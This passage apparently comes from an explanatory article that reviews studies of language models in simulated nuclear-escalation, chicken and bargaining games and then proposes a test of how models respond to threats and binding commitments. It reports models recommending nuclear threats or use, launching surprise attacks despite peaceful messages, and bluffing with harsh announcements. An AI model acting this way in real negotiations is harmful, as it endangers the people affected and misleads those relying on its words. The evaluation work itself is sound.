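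In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

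This seems hard to reconcile with Payne's report that at least one side reached a score of 450 in 95% of his games. Part of the difference comes from the number of decisions. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two choices per turn. If each choice independently had a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it at least once. Payne's broader definition of nuclear use and the reward for aggressive actions could account for much of the rest. A low rate per decision can therefore still add up to a high risk over a long negotiation.

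Jensen and colleagues also found that models often changed their answers when given the same prompt again. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. The researchers shuffled the options each time and sampled answers with some randomness, so a single answer is a poor guide to what a model will usually do. Answers also varied by country, with seven of the eight models choosing nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

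Affonso tested models in chicken itself, which neither nuclear study did, using an ordinary version and one with a larger penalty for crashing. He measured risk-taking as the share of rounds in which a model chose the risky option. That share was below 0.09 for 20 of the 25 models, which means they nearly always swerved.

Such caution would hurt B in the dispute over capacity. If B holds only 9% of the time, A's expected payoff is 6.4 units from holding and 4.7 from yielding. A rival that knew how rarely B holds would therefore always hold, and B would usually end with 2 units. Two cautious agents would do well against each other, because they would split the units evenly most of the time.

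How much caution is reasonable depends on how much damage a crash does. Affonso's headline figure combines both of his versions, so readers can't tell from it whether models became more careful when the crash was worse. The newest models played only against fixed strategies, with a single trial of each combination, so their results are also imprecise.

The models in Affonso's bargaining games also made moderate demands. When they played each other, they asked for 32% to 51% of the total on average, and those that cooperated most in other games didn't demand less. This is closer to how people behaved in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment than to the theory in which agents who can bind themselves demand everything. But Affonso's models couldn't choose to bind themselves before bargaining, so the result doesn't show what they would do if they could.

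### Why a model's reputation doesn't carry over

The models' rankings changed from one experiment to another. In Payne's open-ended games, Claude Sonnet 4 escalated hard and won every game against other models, while GPT-5.2 held back. In Chupilkin's games, Claude Sonnet was the least aggressive model, with war in 32.5% of its games, and GPT-5 was the most aggressive, with war in 96.3%. The experiments used different model versions and different rules. Payne's players could move gradually through many levels of force, while Chupilkin's had only one way to attack.

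Affonso found that cooperation rates on the same games differed widely between models from the same developer. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the rate fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 to 57% with Gemini 3. A company that updated its agent could therefore change how the agent bargains without intending to.

A model can also change its behaviour within a game and surprise a rival that has studied it. Several of GPT-5.2's opponents noticed that it often announced harsh measures and then did less. Shortly before one deadline, Gemini treated a warning as another bluff and pressed harder. GPT-5.2 then announced and chose a wider nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into full-scale war. Gemini's estimate may have been reasonable given GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour, but that behaviour came from turns when GPT-5.2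 still had time to recover.

### Messages without commitment

War was less common in Chupilkin's results when the agents could send messages, but the timing suggests that reading those messages explains little of the drop. The agents saw each other's messages only from the following period onward, so none had received a message in the first period. Nearly all of the drop came in that period, when 33 games ended in war with messages and 51 without. Only one other war began later in the version with messages.

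The messages themselves therefore can't have prevented those early attacks. An agent may have been more willing to cooperate because it knew it would be able to communicate, or because it had written a peaceful message of its own. Messages may have helped to keep the peace afterwards, but peace was already stable without them, as 28 of the 29 basic games that survived the first period lasted to the end.

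Some messages resembled proposals for a commitment. In one game, GPT-5 promised never to attack without announcing it one period in advance. A binding promise of this kind would have removed the fear of a surprise attack, but nothing enforced it. Among the games with messages that still ended in war, 79% had only one attacker, compared with 48% in the basic version, so these wars more often involved an attack on an agent that had held back.

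The announcements in Payne's simulation were not binding either, and each model in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues made only a single recommendation. These experiments show how models use words and react to a rival's record. They don't show whether a model would treat a binding commitment differently from an empty announcement, the distinction that matters most in theories of threats. The procedure below is designed to test this.

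### Setting up a test

The dispute over the network link can serve as the test. A scripted agent, A, demands 8 of the 10 units, and the model under test plays B. As before, B keeps 2 units if it concedes and gets −10 if A shuts down the link. If B refuses and A backs down, they split the units evenly.

The instructions should state these payoffs and what B's principal wants, such as the highest average number of units. Without a stated aim, a refusal could reflect either poor judgement or a different view of success. In some runs, the tester should ask B what will happen if it refuses. A model that answers wrongly has misunderstood the threat, so its choice is weak evidence of its willingness to resist one. The tester should omit the question from other runs, because answering it may change B's choice.

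The test needs a baseline in which A makes the same demand without a threat. If B concedes in 10% of baseline runs and 25% of runs with the threat, the threat raised the rate by 15 percentage points. If the baseline rate is 35% instead, the threat backfired. Runs in which A makes no demand would also show whether B gives up units or makes threats without pressure.

The tester should vary severity and credibility separately. Payne's more severe actions differed from the milder ones in both what they did and what they threatened, so he couldn't isolate either effect. Here, the tester can change B's loss from the shutdown while keeping the chance of a shutdown fixed, and then do the reverse. The table shows which choice gives B the higher average payoff from this encounter alone.

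| Chance that A carries out the threat | Shutdown leaves B at −2.5 | Shutdown leaves B at −10 | Shutdown leaves B at −25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 15% | Refuse | Refuse | Concede |
| 30% | Refuse | Concede | Concede |
| 60% | Concede | Concede | Concede |

A model that considers only the severity of the threatened harm will concede throughout the right-hand column, even when the chance that A carries out the threat is only 5%. If it considers only that chance, it will give the same answer across each row. Always refusing may be sensible against rivals that can predict the refusal, but a model that does so will do badly against the scripted A, which makes its threats whatever policy the model follows.

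### Testing commitments and deadlines

The tester can test commitments by presenting the same threat in three ways. In the first, A only announces the threat and can decide what to do after B refuses. In the second, a short program shuts down the link as soon as B refuses, and B can read the program and confirm that it will run. In the third, A claims to have such a program but offers no proof.

If B refuses and A is still free to choose, A gets −4 from the shutdown and 5 from an even split. If A cares only about its payoff in this encounter, B should refuse the bare announcement and concede to the working program. B's response to the unproven claim should depend on how likely B thinks it is to be true. A model that responds to all three in the same way fails to distinguish a commitment from a claim, and a rival could exploit that without giving anything up.

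The model should also take A's place, choosing whether to demand 8 units, whether to threaten and whether to use the program. The tester should record what the model announces separately from what it does, as Payne did, and count how often it carries out a threat it could have abandoned. Some models might carry out a threat they had only announced, because they tend to be consistent. Their threats would then be credible without the program, but each refusal would lead to a shutdown that the operator might not want.

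Another version would let two models try to bind themselves to demanding 8 units at the same time. Each attempt would work half the time, and failed talks would leave both models with nothing. In theory, a quarter of the talks should fail. A higher failure rate would show that the agents hold out even when their own attempts have failed. A lower rate might mean that they have adopted a norm of equal division.

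To test the effect of deadlines, the tester should follow Chupilkin's design, using one scenario, changing only the sentence about its length and ending every game after the same number of rounds. The tester should also vary the ending rule, so that either each agent keeps its units or the agent with more units takes them all. Payne's resource scenario combined a known deadline with a winner-takes-all rule. Running all four combinations of deadline and ending rule would show whether models respond to the deadline, to the rule or only to both together.

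The first tests should exclude accidents, so that every breakdown comes from a choice. The tester can then add a small chance that A's program shuts down the link by mistake, and compare how B responds when it has been told this can happen and when it hasn't. The results should always list the actions the models chose separately from accidental ones.

### Repetitions, wording and measures

A test needs about 250 independent trials per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between concession rates of 15% and 25%. The 12 combinations in the table and the baseline would therefore need 3,250 short exchanges per model. That is far more than Payne's 21 games but far fewer than the roughly 47,600 responses that Jensen and colleagues collected from each model.

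Running 25 versions of a prompt 10 times each is better than running one prompt 250 times, which would show how the model responds to that prompt rather than to threats in general. Some versions could describe a business dispute, others a military one, and others a game with no story. The versions should also vary the order and names of the options, and some should use another language. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewording the description of a crisis changed models' decisions, and some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

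If a model responds the same way in all 10 runs of a version, those runs provide little more information than one. The analysis should therefore treat each version as the unit and compare averages across versions, as Jensen and colleagues did with their scenarios. They also recommend checking whether a fixed list of options leaves out answers a model would otherwise give. In the capacity dispute, B might offer 6 units or ask for proof that the program works, so some runs should let it reply freely.

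The tester should define the main outcomes before running the test:

| Outcome | What to record |
|---|---|
| Concession | How many units B gives up, including partial offers |
| Counter-threat | Whether B threatens A, and whether it then acts |
| Breakdown | How often the link goes down |
| Payoff | What each side gets on average |

Researchers should count milder words or a milder action as a concession only if B gives something up. They must also report payoffs alongside the other measures, because a model that refuses most threats can look firm and still lose more from shutdowns than it saves by refusing.

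These runs measure how B responds to a rival that threatens whatever response it expects. In a second stage, A should see B's record and decide whether to threaten. If B concedes to 70% of binding threats, just below the rate at which A would gain by threatening, it would look weak in the first stage but might face no threats in the second. If A threatens anyway, either A has misjudged B or B's record doesn't predict its next response.

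The final runs should use the complete agent, with the same instructions, software and human review that it will have in real negotiations. A change to any of these, or an update to the model, is a reason to repeat the test.
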